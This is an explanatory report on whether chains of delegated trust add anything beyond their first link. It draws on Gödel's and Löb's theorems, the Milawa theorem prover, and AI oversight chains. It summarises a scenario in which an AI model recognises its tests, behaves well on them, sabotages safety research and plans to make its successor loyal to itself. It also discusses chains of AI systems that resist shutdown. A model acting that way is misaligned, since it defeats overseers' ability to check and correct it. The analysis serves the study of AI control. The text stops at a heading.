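# Does a chain of delegated trust add anything beyond its first link?

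## What does it mean for one link to vouch for the next?

A chain of delegated trust is a sequence of people, theories, keys or machines in which each link vouches for the next and only the first is trusted directly. A web browser accepts a site's key because another key signed it, and a patient accepts a surgeon on a family doctor's recommendation. Several proposals for keeping control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) similarly have one model examine a second, stronger one. Logicians, computer scientists and economists have each studied versions of this arrangement. Their results can look contradictory, because some show that a chain establishes nothing its first link could not have established alone, while others show very large gains.

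Suppose a person trusts model A. A examines model B and reports that B is reliable, and B examines model C and reports that C is reliable too. The person then asks C whether a large program has a security flaw, and C answers that it has none. The person cannot check this answer, and knows about C only from B's report and about B only from A's. Any reason to believe C therefore depends on A's report about B. If A misjudged B, the person has no reason left to believe C, even if C happens to be right.

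A may be able to tell that B works carefully without being able to do B's work, just as a family doctor can often tell a good surgeon from a bad one without being able to operate. Asking A directly would therefore have been enough only if A could have answered the question. Much depends on how much easier it is to judge a helper than to replace one. In formal logic, where to vouch is to prove, the difference can vanish, because a theory that proves all of another theory's theorems true can already prove those theorems itself. This report uses "collapse" to mean that the first link could already establish everything the whole chain can.

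### What a link can vouch for

Vouching is one link's assurance that the next has a stated property. Three properties recur, and arguments about chains often go wrong by switching from one to another.

A link can vouch for the truth of what the next link says, usually within some limited subject. It can vouch for agreement, meaning that the next link shares its judgement or goals. Or it can vouch for authority, meaning that the next link has permission to act. In the example above, A might report that B's findings about software are correct, that B wants what A wants, or that B is allowed to start a training run on the company's computers.

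Any of these can hold without the others. An exact copy of a mistaken adviser agrees with the original and repeats the mistake. A rival's accountant may tell only the truth and still want the client to fail. A valid pass authorizes a clerk to enter the building but is not evidence that the clerk is honest.

When A vouches that B shares its goals, the assurance is only as good as those goals. If A's goals are bad, then the more accurately A vouches for B's agreement, the more likely it is that B's goals are bad too, yet the person at the start of the chain may hear only that B has "passed". Vouching for B's truthfulness doesn't have this problem, because if B really does say only true things about software, that remains so whatever A's motives were for saying it.

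### What a chain can add

"Adding something" has several meanings too. A chain might reach conclusions that the first link could not have reached. It might reach the same conclusions with fewer resources or fewer errors. Or it might do things the first link cannot do at all. Each of these compares the whole chain with the first link working alone, so the answer also depends on what the first link has to work with, such as whether a person has one afternoon or a thousand years.

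A chain of trust can save work without supporting any new conclusions. Suppose a depositor wants to know whether a bank manager's accounts are accurate, and trusts a financial regulator. The regulator vouches for an auditor, which vouches for the accounts. If the regulator employs accountants as good as the auditor's, with the same right to demand documents, the chain gives no new conclusions, because the regulator's own staff could have found every error that the auditor finds. The chain still saves the regulator work, because inspecting one audit firm takes less effort than inspecting the forty banks it audits.

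Delegation may reduce reliability. Suppose the regulator judges audit firms correctly 95% of the time, a good firm judges accounts correctly 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. Both judgements are then right in only about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). If the regulator's staff were as accurate as a good firm, they would be right 95% of the time by doing the audit themselves. These figures are invented, and a regulator that repeats a sample of audits and makes the firm correct its errors could reverse the result.

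Suppose instead that only the auditor may enter the vault and count the cash, while the regulator sees only documents. The auditor can now learn something the regulator could never have worked out from those documents, so the chain leads to a new conclusion. The chain also adds a capability that has little to do with knowledge. The manager can make loans, which the regulator cannot, and depositors are willing to fund those loans because the chain lets them trust the manager.

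AI companies already use short chains, mainly to save human reviewing time. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet IT之家, the AI company Anthropic runs a monitoring system over the work its AI agents have finished. The system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly the 50 most urgent go to human reviewers. No practical number of reviewers could read everything, so for nearly all of that work they depend on the monitor's judgement that it needs no human attention. These counts don't show whether the arrangement is also more reliable than having humans read a small random sample.

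### Some terms from logic and computing

The sharpest results about chains come from mathematics, where the links are theories or programs and "trust" has an exact meaning.

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and fixed rules for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the addition and multiplication of whole numbers and allow proof by induction.

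A theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms. It is sound if it proves only true sentences, either in general or within a stated class of sentences. Soundness in general implies consistency, because two contradictory sentences cannot both be true. But a consistent theory can still prove false sentences, just as a witness can tell a consistent story that is entirely false. So an overseer that checks only whether a model's answers fit together has vouched for their consistency, which is a much weaker property than truth.

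Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, limits what a theory can prove about itself. Let T be a consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program can list, and let Con(T) be the arithmetical sentence that expresses "T is consistent". Then T does not prove Con(T).

A theory can therefore be consistent but unsound. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians assume, then the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is false. Adding it to PA still gives a consistent theory, because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so proves nothing that contradicts the new axiom.

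T also cannot prove the consistency of a stronger theory that includes all of T's axioms, since that would give it a proof of its own consistency. T can prove the consistency of some weaker theories. For example, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, proves Con(PA). Vouching by proof therefore tends to run from stronger systems to weaker ones, while most AI proposals need a weaker system to vouch for a stronger one.

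The formal counterpart of "trust whatever this theory proves" is a reflection principle. For a theory T, it asserts of each sentence φ in some class:

if T proves φ, then φ.

This is a stronger assurance than consistency. When φ is the false sentence "0 = 1", the principle becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, the principle implies that T does not prove 0 = 1, which for the usual theories amounts to consistency. So by Gödel's theorem, T cannot prove its own reflection principle for any class that contains "0 = 1".

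None of this accounts for effort. To a logician, a proof with 10³⁰ lines is as good as one with ten. Complexity theory is the part of computer science that studies how much work problems require. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, the length of its input. With n = 100, a program that takes n³ steps needs a million, which a laptop finishes at once, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, more than any existing computer could perform. Theorists therefore treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". A chain that collapses in the logician's sense can still save enough work to make a large difference.

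Complexity theorists also study a pair that resembles two links of a chain, in which a strong prover argues for an answer and a weaker verifier checks the argument. Suppose the prover claims that a number several hundred digits long is the product of two smaller ones. Finding the factors may take enormous computing power, but once the prover hands them over, the verifier only has to multiply. A wrong pair gives a different product, so the verifier doesn't need to judge the prover's honesty, and nobody has to vouch for the prover. The person who relied on A, B and C had no such test for C's answer and had to rely on C's reputation.

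### How the idea entered AI

Stuart Armstrong (2008), in *Chaining God*, proposed an early version of the chain for AI and asked readers of a mailing list to find its faults. He assumed that self-improving AI systems were possible and would end up far beyond human understanding. He argued that neither a single wish to carry out nor more elaborate goals built from what humanity would want on reflection would make such a system safe. Instead, he wanted the top system's trustworthiness checked at every step, by the system itself and by a series of gradually lesser intelligences reaching back to humans.

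If a person has ability h and each system exceeds the one before it by a small amount e, the chain reaches h + ne after n steps. Small steps are appealing because no link has to judge anything more than e above itself. But the chain works only if such small steps exist and a slightly weaker mind can catch a slightly stronger one in a lie, and the arithmetic doesn't support either assumption.

Armstrong also divided the labour between the two ends of the chain. He wrote that people are hopeless at predicting what a given moral system would lead to but good at judging whether a described outcome is acceptable, so the machine would work out the consequences and people would accept or reject them. This is close to the relation between prover and verifier. The large difference is that a verifier can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, whereas a person who approves a predicted future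 still has to trust that the prediction is right, and the chain is meant to supply that trust. In an abstract for an Oxford seminar, Armstrong described his approach as reducing the hard problem of making AI friendly to the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

He called the procedure "political and imperfect", because the result would depend on human decisions along the way and it aimed for a very good outcome rather than the best one. The entry on his proposal at LessWrong, an online forum for discussing rationality and AI, lists other drawbacks. Each system can improve only as far as its predecessor can follow, supervision at every level slows development, and the chain draws only on the values people hold now. On that account, the chain adds capability, but its values stay tied to the first link. It also needs a first machine that people have good reason to trust, and building one may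 be no easier than building a trustworthy superintelligence directly.

The edit history of *AGI Chaining*, by Alex_Altair, sets out what should happen when a link fails (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities). If a system at any level, or another party, reports that the system is untrustworthy, the operators should gather diagnostic information and start again from scratch. They should also start again if the chain passes its checks and then behaves badly. If the chain resists shutdown and has the power to prevent it, people can only negotiate. A break that nobody can see is probably fatal. Every remedy depends on somebody noticing the failure, so the scheme is weakest when a bad link looks the same as a good one.

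The best-known recent version of the chain is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which a company called OpenBrain has its models do more and more of its research. One model, Agent-3, tests its successor, Agent-4. The tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. Meanwhile it plans to make the next model, Agent-5, loyal to itself instead of to the Spec, the company's written rules. Had the plan worked, Agent-4 could have truthfully vouched that Agent-5 agreed with it. Agent-3, though weaker than Agent-4, eventually raises the alarm after finding that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety research, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage.

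In one of the two endings OpenBrain then slows down and builds a new series of models.

| Model | Who can follow its reasoning | Its place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | Humans, who read it in English | Has wrong goals, but cannot hide a plot; serves as a testbed |
| Safer-2 | Humans | Same design, with a training method that instils the intended goals |
| Safer-3 | Safer-2, but no longer humans | Much more able; designs its successor |
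| Safer-4 | The human researchers cannot keep up | Far beyond the best humans in every field |

The plan is to repeat the step from Safer-2 to Safer-3 indefinitely, with each model overseeing stronger ones. By the time of Safer-4, AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe to use. OpenBrain's researchers disagree about whether the models have the right goals, and they know that if Safer-4 does not, they will find out too late. This is what people in the field call the handoff, where humans rely on AI systems to build and vet later ones without being able to check the result. People dispute whether anyone should accept a handoff on these terms, and *AI 2027* does not recommend it. *AI 2027* presents the ending as a plausible way for humans to stay in control and states that its policy advice would be quite different.

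The plan depends heavily on Safer-2, the last model whose reasoning humans can read. OpenBrain's researchers find its training method by trying many and reading the reasoning each one produces. This search favours methods that produce reassuring reasoning, whether or not the model's goals are right. If Safer-2 passed for the wrong reason, it then judges Safer-3 in a domain where no human can see the error. The LessWrong post *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* argues that models which reason in readable English may never become capable enough to do the research the plan requires. Its forecast relied on signs of slowing progress in 2025 that later models have made out of date, but the plan still needs a model that is both readable and very capable.

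The question is practical in late 2026 because Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). Even that figure came from a short chain of models. According to IT之家, Claude studied how staff and models had carried out a sample of about 15,000 tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated how far AI had automated them.

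## If a theory proves the next one sound, can the next prove anything new?

If each formal theory in a chain proves the next one sound, a short argument shows that no later theory can prove a sentence the first cannot. The chain can still greatly reduce the work needed to prove a sentence.

Take two theories, T₀ and T₁, each containing a modest amount of arithmetic. T₀ vouches for T₁ on some class of sentences if, for every sentence φ in that class, T₀ proves the reflection principle

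if T₁ proves φ, then φ.

Now suppose that T₁ proves some sentence σ in the class.

1. T₁'s proof of σ is a finite list of lines, so checking it takes only a finite calculation.
2. T₀ contains enough arithmetic to carry out that calculation, so T₀ proves the sentence "T₁ proves σ".
3. T₀ also proves "if T₁ proves σ, then σ", because it vouches for T₁ on this class.
4. From these two sentences, T₀ proves σ.

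So within the class, T₀ proves everything that T₁ proves. For example, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) is true, so every theorem of PA is also a theorem of set theory.

The argument doesn't require T₁ to be sound. If T₀ proves that T₁ is sound but T₁ has false theorems, then T₀ proves those false sentences too. The argument also starts from a proof of σ that somebody has already found in T₁. It shows that a proof of σ exists in T₀, but people working only in T₀ might never have thought to look for one.

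The theories also get weaker along the chain. If the class contains "0 = 1", then T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, which T₁ cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. T₀ therefore proves at least one sentence that T₁ does not, as well as every sentence in the class that T₁ proves.

### Chains of any length

Suppose T₀ proves T₁ sound, T₁ proves T₂ sound, T₂ proves T₃ sound, and T₃ proves σ. Applying the argument to the last link shows that T₂ proves σ. Applying it twice more shows that T₁ and then T₀ prove σ. A chain with n links takes n applications. Even an infinite descending sequence of theories proves nothing that T₀ doesn't, because each theorem comes from a theory finitely many links from T₀.

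The argument applies to a sentence σ only if σ belongs to the class covered by the soundness proof at every link. If T₀ proves T₁ sound only for a narrow class of sentences, and each later theory proves the next sound for a wider class, the argument shows only that T₀ proves the later theories' theorems in the narrow class.

On this route every intermediate theory proves σ itself. Chains of people or machines rarely work that way. When the person in the earlier example relied on models A, B and C, A never examined C's answer about the program and only reported that B was reliable. The equivalent for theories is a shortcut in which T₀ takes over T₁'s soundness claim about T₂ and applies it directly to T₂'s proofs.

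T₁'s assurance about T₂ is a sentence (or a collection of sentences), roughly "whatever T₂ proves in the class is true". T₀ can take this assurance over from T₁ only if T₀ proves T₁ sound for a class that includes it. Similarly, a hospital may trust a laboratory's blood results without trusting its opinion of other laboratories. If that laboratory recommends a second one, the hospital has no reason yet to accept the second laboratory's results, unless the first confirms each result and reports it as its own.

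In arithmetic, the usual classes of sentences meet this condition automatically. Logicians classify sentences by their opening phrases. The simplest class that matters here contains the universal sentences, which state that every whole number passes some test that a program can run. The next class contains sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that the pair passes the test", and so on. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, use the fact that soundness for any class whose sentences begin with "for every" can be expressed as a single sentence in that class. So if each theory in the chain proves the next one sound for the same such class, T₀ can prove all of these soundness claims.

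Consistent theories therefore cannot prove each other consistent in a circle. Suppose that T₀ proves T₁ consistent, T₁ proves T₂ consistent, and T₂ proves T₀ consistent. Claims of consistency are universal sentences, so T₀ could chain these proofs into a proof of its own consistency, as Łełyk and Walsh point out. Gödel's theorem rules this out because T₀ is consistent.

### What a proof of consistency passes on

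If T₀ proves only that T₁ is consistent, it inherits fewer of T₁'s theorems, but it still inherits the universal ones. Suppose T₁ proves that every number passes a certain test. T₀ can prove this too, because if some number n failed, the steps of the test on n would give a proof in T₁ that n fails. T₁ would then be inconsistent, which contradicts what T₀ has proved.

Fermat's last theorem has this form. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and a computer can test any choice of the four numbers. If we knew only that a theory was consistent, we could still trust its proof of the theorem.

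The reasoning fails for a sentence of the form "there is a number with this property." If there is no such number, no single calculation refutes the sentence, because there is always another number to try. A consistent theory can therefore prove a sentence of this form that is false.

For a worked example, let T₀ be PA together with the axiom Con(PA), "PA is consistent". Let T₁ be PA together with the opposite axiom, "PA is inconsistent", the earlier example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, in three steps:

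1. PA can prove Gödel's second theorem about itself, in the form "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA)".
2. T₀ has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves that PA does not prove Con(PA).
3. If T₁'s axioms led to a contradiction, then PA would refute "PA is inconsistent" and so would prove Con(PA). T₀ has just proved that PA does no such thing, so it concludes that T₁'s axioms do not lead to a contradiction.

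Yet T₁ proves that some number encodes a PA proof of "0 = 1". This is false if PA is consistent, and T₀ refutes it directly from the axiom Con(PA). So T₀ correctly proves that T₁ is consistent, even though T₁ proves a false statement that T₀ refutes.

Checking numbers one at a time would not expose the error. For each particular number, both T₀ and T₁ prove that it does not encode a proof of "0 = 1". The only error is T₁'s theorem that some number does encode one.

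Łełyk and Walsh note that a theory's existence claims of this simple kind are all true exactly when the theory is consistent with every true universal sentence. A stronger assurance would have to establish that consistency. T₁ fails this requirement because its extra axiom contradicts Con(PA), which is a true universal sentence. T₁'s own theorems don't contradict each other, so someone vetting T₁ would have to compare it with truths from outside T₁.

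### Shorter proofs and faster checking

Using T₁ can still save work, even though T₀ can prove every sentence that T₁ proves. Suppose a typical sentence takes d lines to prove directly in T₀ but only s lines to prove in T₁ and check, and that proving T₁ sound takes L lines, once. Relying on T₁ then takes fewer lines in total after more than L/(d − s) sentences.

Milawa is a clear working example. It is a theorem prover, a program that helps people find proofs and checks them. Engineers use such programs to verify hardware and software, where proofs are often too long for people to check. But a prover capable of that work is itself complicated and may contain errors. In a 2009 dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, the computer scientist Jared Davis addressed this problem with a series of eleven proof checkers, each after the first verified by the one before it. The manual page *Milawa*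 for ACL2, the older theorem prover on which Davis modelled the system, describes the result as a chain: people trust checker A, A establishes that B is trustworthy, B does the same for C, and so on.

Milawa's Level 1 checker accepts only proofs that spell out every primitive step, while higher-level checkers accept larger steps. A user can replace the current checker only after it has accepted a proof of what Davis called a fidelity claim. The claim is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, a Level 1 proof of the same formula exists. Level 11 can therefore prove nothing that Level 1 could not.

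Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, show how such a claim works for a single rule. Level 2 accepts the step from "A or B" to "B or A". Level 1 has no such rule, but it can get there in a short detour:

1. "A or B" is given.
2. "Not A, or A" is an instance of a primitive rule.
3. Another primitive rule, called cut, combines these two lines into "B or A".

Davis wrote a small function that produces this detour for any A and B, and proved that its output always passes the Level 1 checker. Because the proof guarantees that a Level 1 version exists, the Level 2 checker can accept the step without running the function. A similar rule for regrouping a list of alternatives takes eight steps at Level 1 and one at Level 2.

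Level 2 adds 26 rules of this sort. The proof that it is faithful to Level 1 used 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes, although about 80% of the definitions and theorems came from general libraries. Later levels add rules for equality, for splitting a problem into cases and for rewriting expressions. Level 11 can apply whole strategies for finding proofs as a single step.

To measure the savings, Davis and Myreen proved the same moderately difficult theorem at every level. The table lists proof sizes in millions of cons cells, the two-part units from which the programming language Lisp builds its data.

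| Level | Rules it adds | Proof size (millions of cells) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules only | Failed after using more than 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | Basic logical rules | 8,289 | 8 h 44 min |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 1 h 29 min |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 31 min |
| 9 | Simple rewriting | 129 | 7 min |
| 11 | All remaining strategies | 27 | 3 min |

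From Level 2 to Level 11, the proof shrank by a factor of about 300, and checking became about 190 times faster. However, the proof took slightly longer to check at Level 5 than at Level 4, and Davis and Myreen note that the savings depend heavily on which rules a proof uses.

The failure at Level 1 is the most relevant to what a chain adds. The fidelity claims guarantee that a Level 1 proof of this theorem exists, but the attempt to write it out ran out of memory. J Strother Moore, one of ACL2's creators, makes the general point in an abstract titled *Milawa* that the trusted checker could check the low-level proof, resource constraints aside, but nobody has to generate it. So the chain gives no new conclusions in principle, but in practice it let people establish a theorem that they could not have established with only the first link and the memory they had.

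Davis needed intermediate levels because even a Level 2 proof that the top level is faithful would have been too large to construct. Each new level had to be powerful enough to shorten later proofs, yet simple enough for the current checker to verify. Armstrong's chain of minds also relied on small steps, but nobody knows whether a slightly weaker mind can reliably judge a slightly stronger one. In Milawa, the weaker checker can do so because a higher level only takes larger steps through the same logic and reaches no conclusion outside it.

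This limited meaning also explains why Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent the logic from proving a fidelity claim. The claim compares two checkers and does not assert that Level 1's theorems are true, so the logic can prove it without proving its own soundness. Belief in Level 1 needs a separate justification. Davis argued in his dissertation that the Level 1 program was simple enough for mathematicians to verify in the ordinary way, by reading it.

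Davis and Myreen later replaced much of that reading with a proof in HOL4, a theorem prover based on a more expressive logic. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700-line program at its base follows that logic, and that a purpose-built Lisp system runs the program correctly as machine code. Together these results establish that Milawa never accepts a false statement when it runs on that system. The results still depend on HOL4, a mathematical model of the processor and a few hundred lines of unverified supporting code. In effect, Davis and Myreen added a link before Level 1, so people now have to trust HOL4 first.

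### Theories that assume the last one was sound

In the chains so far, each theory proves the next one sound. Logicians have also studied sequences that run the other way, where each new theory adds the assumption that the previous one is consistent or sound. Later theories in these sequences do prove new things. For instance, PA + Con(PA) has a one-line proof of Con(PA), which PA does not prove.

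Alan Turing, in *Systems of logic based on ordinals* (1939), studied what happens when this step is repeated. Start with T₀ = PA, and let each later theory be

Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ + Con(Tₖ).

Each theory is stronger than the last, provided PA is sound. But T₀ does not prove any of the added axioms, so somebody has to accept them on other grounds. If the starting theory is consistent but not sound, the first step can make it inconsistent. The theory in the worked example, PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", contains PA and therefore proves its own inconsistency. Adding the assumption that it is consistent produces a contradiction.

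Gödel observed in 1936 that a stronger theory can also drastically shorten the proofs of some sentences that the old theory could already prove. No computable function of the new proof's length gives an upper limit on the length of the old one.

Turing continued the sequence past all the finite stages. At stage ω, the first position after all the whole numbers, the theory has all the axioms added so far. Stage ω + 1 adds the assumption that this combined theory is consistent. These positions are called ordinals, and the sequence can continue through many more of them.

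To write the sentence "the theory at stage ω is consistent", one needs a program that lists the theory's axioms, and many programs produce the same list. An ordinal notation is a particular way of describing an ordinal by a program. Two notations for the same ordinal can lead to theories that prove different things.

Turing showed that for any true universal sentence (one of the same form as Fermat's last theorem), there is a notation for ω + 1 at which the theory built by repeatedly assuming consistency proves that sentence. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) quotes Turing calling this result "of no value", because choosing the right notation already assumes that the sentence is true.

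The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* also describes a simpler version of the trick that needs no ordinals. A program D prints the axioms of PA one after another. Between axioms, D tests whether the next choice of a, b, c and n is a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. If it finds one, it prints "0 = 1" as an extra axiom.

Fermat's last theorem is true, so D prints exactly the axioms of PA. If we add to PA the assumption "the axioms that D prints are consistent", we can prove the theorem in a few lines, whereas Andrew Wiles's proof took well over a hundred pages. The short proof works because a counterexample would make D print "0 = 1", and its axioms would then be inconsistent.

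The short proof gives no reason to believe the theorem. Someone who is certain that PA is consistent but unsure about Fermat's last theorem cannot justify the assumption about D, because to know that D prints only the axioms of PA, they would have to know that no counterexample exists.

Torkel Franzén (2003) made this point about Turing's own construction in *Progressions of theories*. The proof of the target sentence doesn't use the infinite series of consistency axioms that leads up to stage ω + 1. The sequence has to reach ω + 1 only because Turing's system doesn't allow an unusual description of the axioms before stage ω. Franzén concluded that we learn no more about what can be known from the long construction than from the one-step version.

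Solomon Feferman obtained a much stronger theorem in 1962 by adding a uniform reflection principle at each stage instead of a local one. A local principle covers sentences one at a time: if T proves φ, then φ. A uniform principle covers all the instances of a formula together: for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x). The difference matters because a theory can prove φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on without proving that φ holds for every number.

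Local reflection cannot take PA beyond a fixed limit, however often one repeats it. Let T* be PA together with every true universal sentence, and suppose that T* proves every theorem of T, the theory reached so far. Then T* also proves each new axiom of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". If T does not prove φ, then "no number encodes a T proof of φ" is a true universal sentence, so T* contains it, and the new axiom follows. If T does prove φ, then so does T*, and the new axiom again follows. But T* does not prove every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y", so repeated local reflection cannot do so either, although Turing had hoped that sequences like this would.

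Feferman proved that uniform reflection has no such limit. For every true sentence of arithmetic, there is an ordinal notation at which repeated uniform reflection, starting from PA, proves it. The ordinal can always be smaller than ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

This too comes from the choice of notation. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give a new proof that makes this easy to see. For any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct a program that arranges numbers in an order. The order is a well-order, meaning that every non-empty set of its members has a first one, exactly when φ is true. Repeating uniform reflection along this order, and once more at the end, yields an induction principle for the order, which together with PA proves φ. Anyone who could see that the order was a well-order could therefore already know that φ was true.

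Pakhomov and colleagues also show that an order of length ω + 1 is enough to prove any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …". A very deep theorem can therefore need no more stages than a shallow one, provided somebody picks the order with the answer in mind. No single notation works for every sentence, because the theory at that notation would then be consistent, have axioms that a program can list, and prove every truth of arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules this out.

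With natural notations, chosen without regard to any particular sentence, the added assumptions prove things the starting theory can't, and the gains grow with the number of stages. Walsh describes a sequence that starts from a theory much weaker than PA and repeatedly adds the statement that the current theory is consistent. Continued to the ordinal ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, the sequence proves exactly the universal sentences that PA proves. Continued for a second stretch of the same length, it proves exactly those that PA + Con(PA) proves. Logicians recognise a natural notation when they see one, but according to Walsh nobody has a precise definition.

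Whether the first link is responsible for such gains depends on what counts as the first link. PA as a theory contributes nothing to the extra conclusions, because it does not prove Con(PA). But the first link could also include a person's reasons for accepting PA. People usually accept PA because its axioms seem true, which is also a reason to accept that PA is consistent and that its theorems are true. On this view, they already had grounds for the stronger theories, although PA does not express those grounds.

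If PA is sound, every theory in the finite part of the sequence is sound too, so the risk doesn't accumulate as it did for the regulator and the auditor, whose errors were independent. Beyond the finite part, the person also has to recognise each notation. Franzén held that a theory further along expresses part of what people implicitly know if they know that its notation stands for an ordinal. A mistake about the notation can lead to inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of a faulty notation in which the theory at a supposed limit stage includes a theory that proves the limit stage's own consistency. By Gödel's theorem both are inconsistent, although every stage adds only the claim that an earlier one was consistent.

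## Can a reasoner trust a successor as strong as itself?

A stronger theory can often prove a weaker one sound, but an AI system that designs its own replacement or edits its own code needs assurance that a reasoner at least as capable as itself is sound. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows why proof alone cannot give that assurance.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving its own reflection principle as a whole. Löb's theorem treats each sentence separately. Let T be a theory with a modest amount of arithmetic and axioms that a program can list. If T proves

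if T proves φ, then φ,

then T already proves φ. So T can vouch for its own proofs of φ only when it has no need to.

The theorem follows from Gödel's in four steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Let T′ be T with the extra axiom "not φ".
2. T′ proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would hold, which contradicts the new axiom.
3. If T′ contained a contradiction, T would prove φ. T′ can prove this fact about itself, and has just proved that T does not prove φ. So T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
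4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent. Adding "not φ" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

The same trouble arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem for any reasoner that can form sentences about itself and meets three conditions. It believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a single "if … then" step, it believes every theorem of its logic, and when it believes something, it believes that it believes it. The standard logics of knowledge and belief include all three conditions. They also assume that known things are true, or at least that beliefs don't contradict each other, and adding Löb's theorem to this assumption makes them inconsistent. Most models of agents in game theory and computer science use one of these logics, so they stay consistent only as long as their agents cannot refer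 to their own beliefs.

### An agent that acts only on proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to machines that build other machines. They modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals. Those agents then do the same, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

Let agent A₀ have a goal G, and let it take an action b only when its theory T₀ proves "if I do b, then G". A₀ is considering whether to build a successor, A₁, which will follow the same rule with theory T₁. The point of building A₁ is that it may find actions A₀ has not thought of. A₀ therefore has to approve it without knowing what it will do, and would like to reason as follows:

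1. Whatever action b A₁ takes, T₁ will have proved "if A₁ does b, then G".
2. Whatever T₁ proves of this form is true.
3. So A₁ will achieve G.

Step 2 is a reflection principle for T₁. If T₁ is the same theory as T₀, by Löb's theorem T₀ can prove step 2 for a particular action only if it already proves that this action achieves G. A₀ would have to check every action A₁ might take, and A₁ would add nothing. The same problem arises if T₁ includes T₀ and more, because showing that T₁'s proofs are reliable would also show that T₀'s are. So A₀ can approve only a successor with a weaker theory, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

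The obstacle arises even when the helper never acts. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver 2013) describes a machine M that may perform some action once it has verified a sentence σ. M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in M's own theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved σ. M now knows that σ is provable but cannot conclude that σ is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass. If the proof is too long to write out, as the Level 1 proof in Milawa was, M can never act on it.

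A₀ can start a longer line of successors if it begins with reflection principles added to PA. Let PA₀ be PA, and let each PAₖ₊₁ be PAₖ together with the reflection principle for PAₖ. An agent that uses PA₃ can prove PA₂ sound and build a successor that uses PA₂. That successor can build one that uses PA₁, which can build one that uses PA. That last agent cannot approve another agent that uses PA, so the line ends after three successors. In general, a line that starts with PAₙ ends after n successors.

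Even infinitely many layers do not let an agent trust a successor as strong as itself. An agent whose theory contains PAₖ for every whole number k can approve a successor with a million or a trillion layers, but it has to choose a number, and each later successor must have fewer layers than the one before. Starting from a larger ordinal only postpones that choice, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

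A trillion layers would be more than enough for any line of machines that people are likely to build, so the length of the line may be a smaller problem than the loss of strength along it. Each agent can prove less than the one that built it, whereas designers want successors that can prove more. No agent in the line can trust its own future proofs either. The loss of strength from one agent to the next can be small, though. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) mentions that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC) proves any finite set of its own axioms consistent. An agent that uses ZFC can therefore vouch for the consistency of a successor that uses the first billion axioms, but not of one that uses them all.

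Two agents can't vouch for each other either. Gödel's theorem already rules out a circle of consistency proofs among consistent theories, and a circle of soundness proofs fails too. Suppose T₀ proves T₁ sound for all sentences and T₁ proves the same about T₀. T₀ then proves everything that T₁ proves, including "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ. By Löb's theorem, T₀ therefore proves every φ, including 0 = 1. By symmetry, both theories are inconsistent, whereas two people who vouch for each other only fail to add evidence. Longer circles of theories are inconsistent for the same reason.

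A theory can still assert its own truth if it lacks some information about itself. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, proved that, given some mild further axioms, a theory is untrue if it states its own truth and identifies exactly which program lists its theorems. The paper also presents families of true theories that refer to themselves and one another and narrowly avoid this combination. This ignorance would be hard to maintain in a machine that can read its own source code.

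### How long can a descending chain be?

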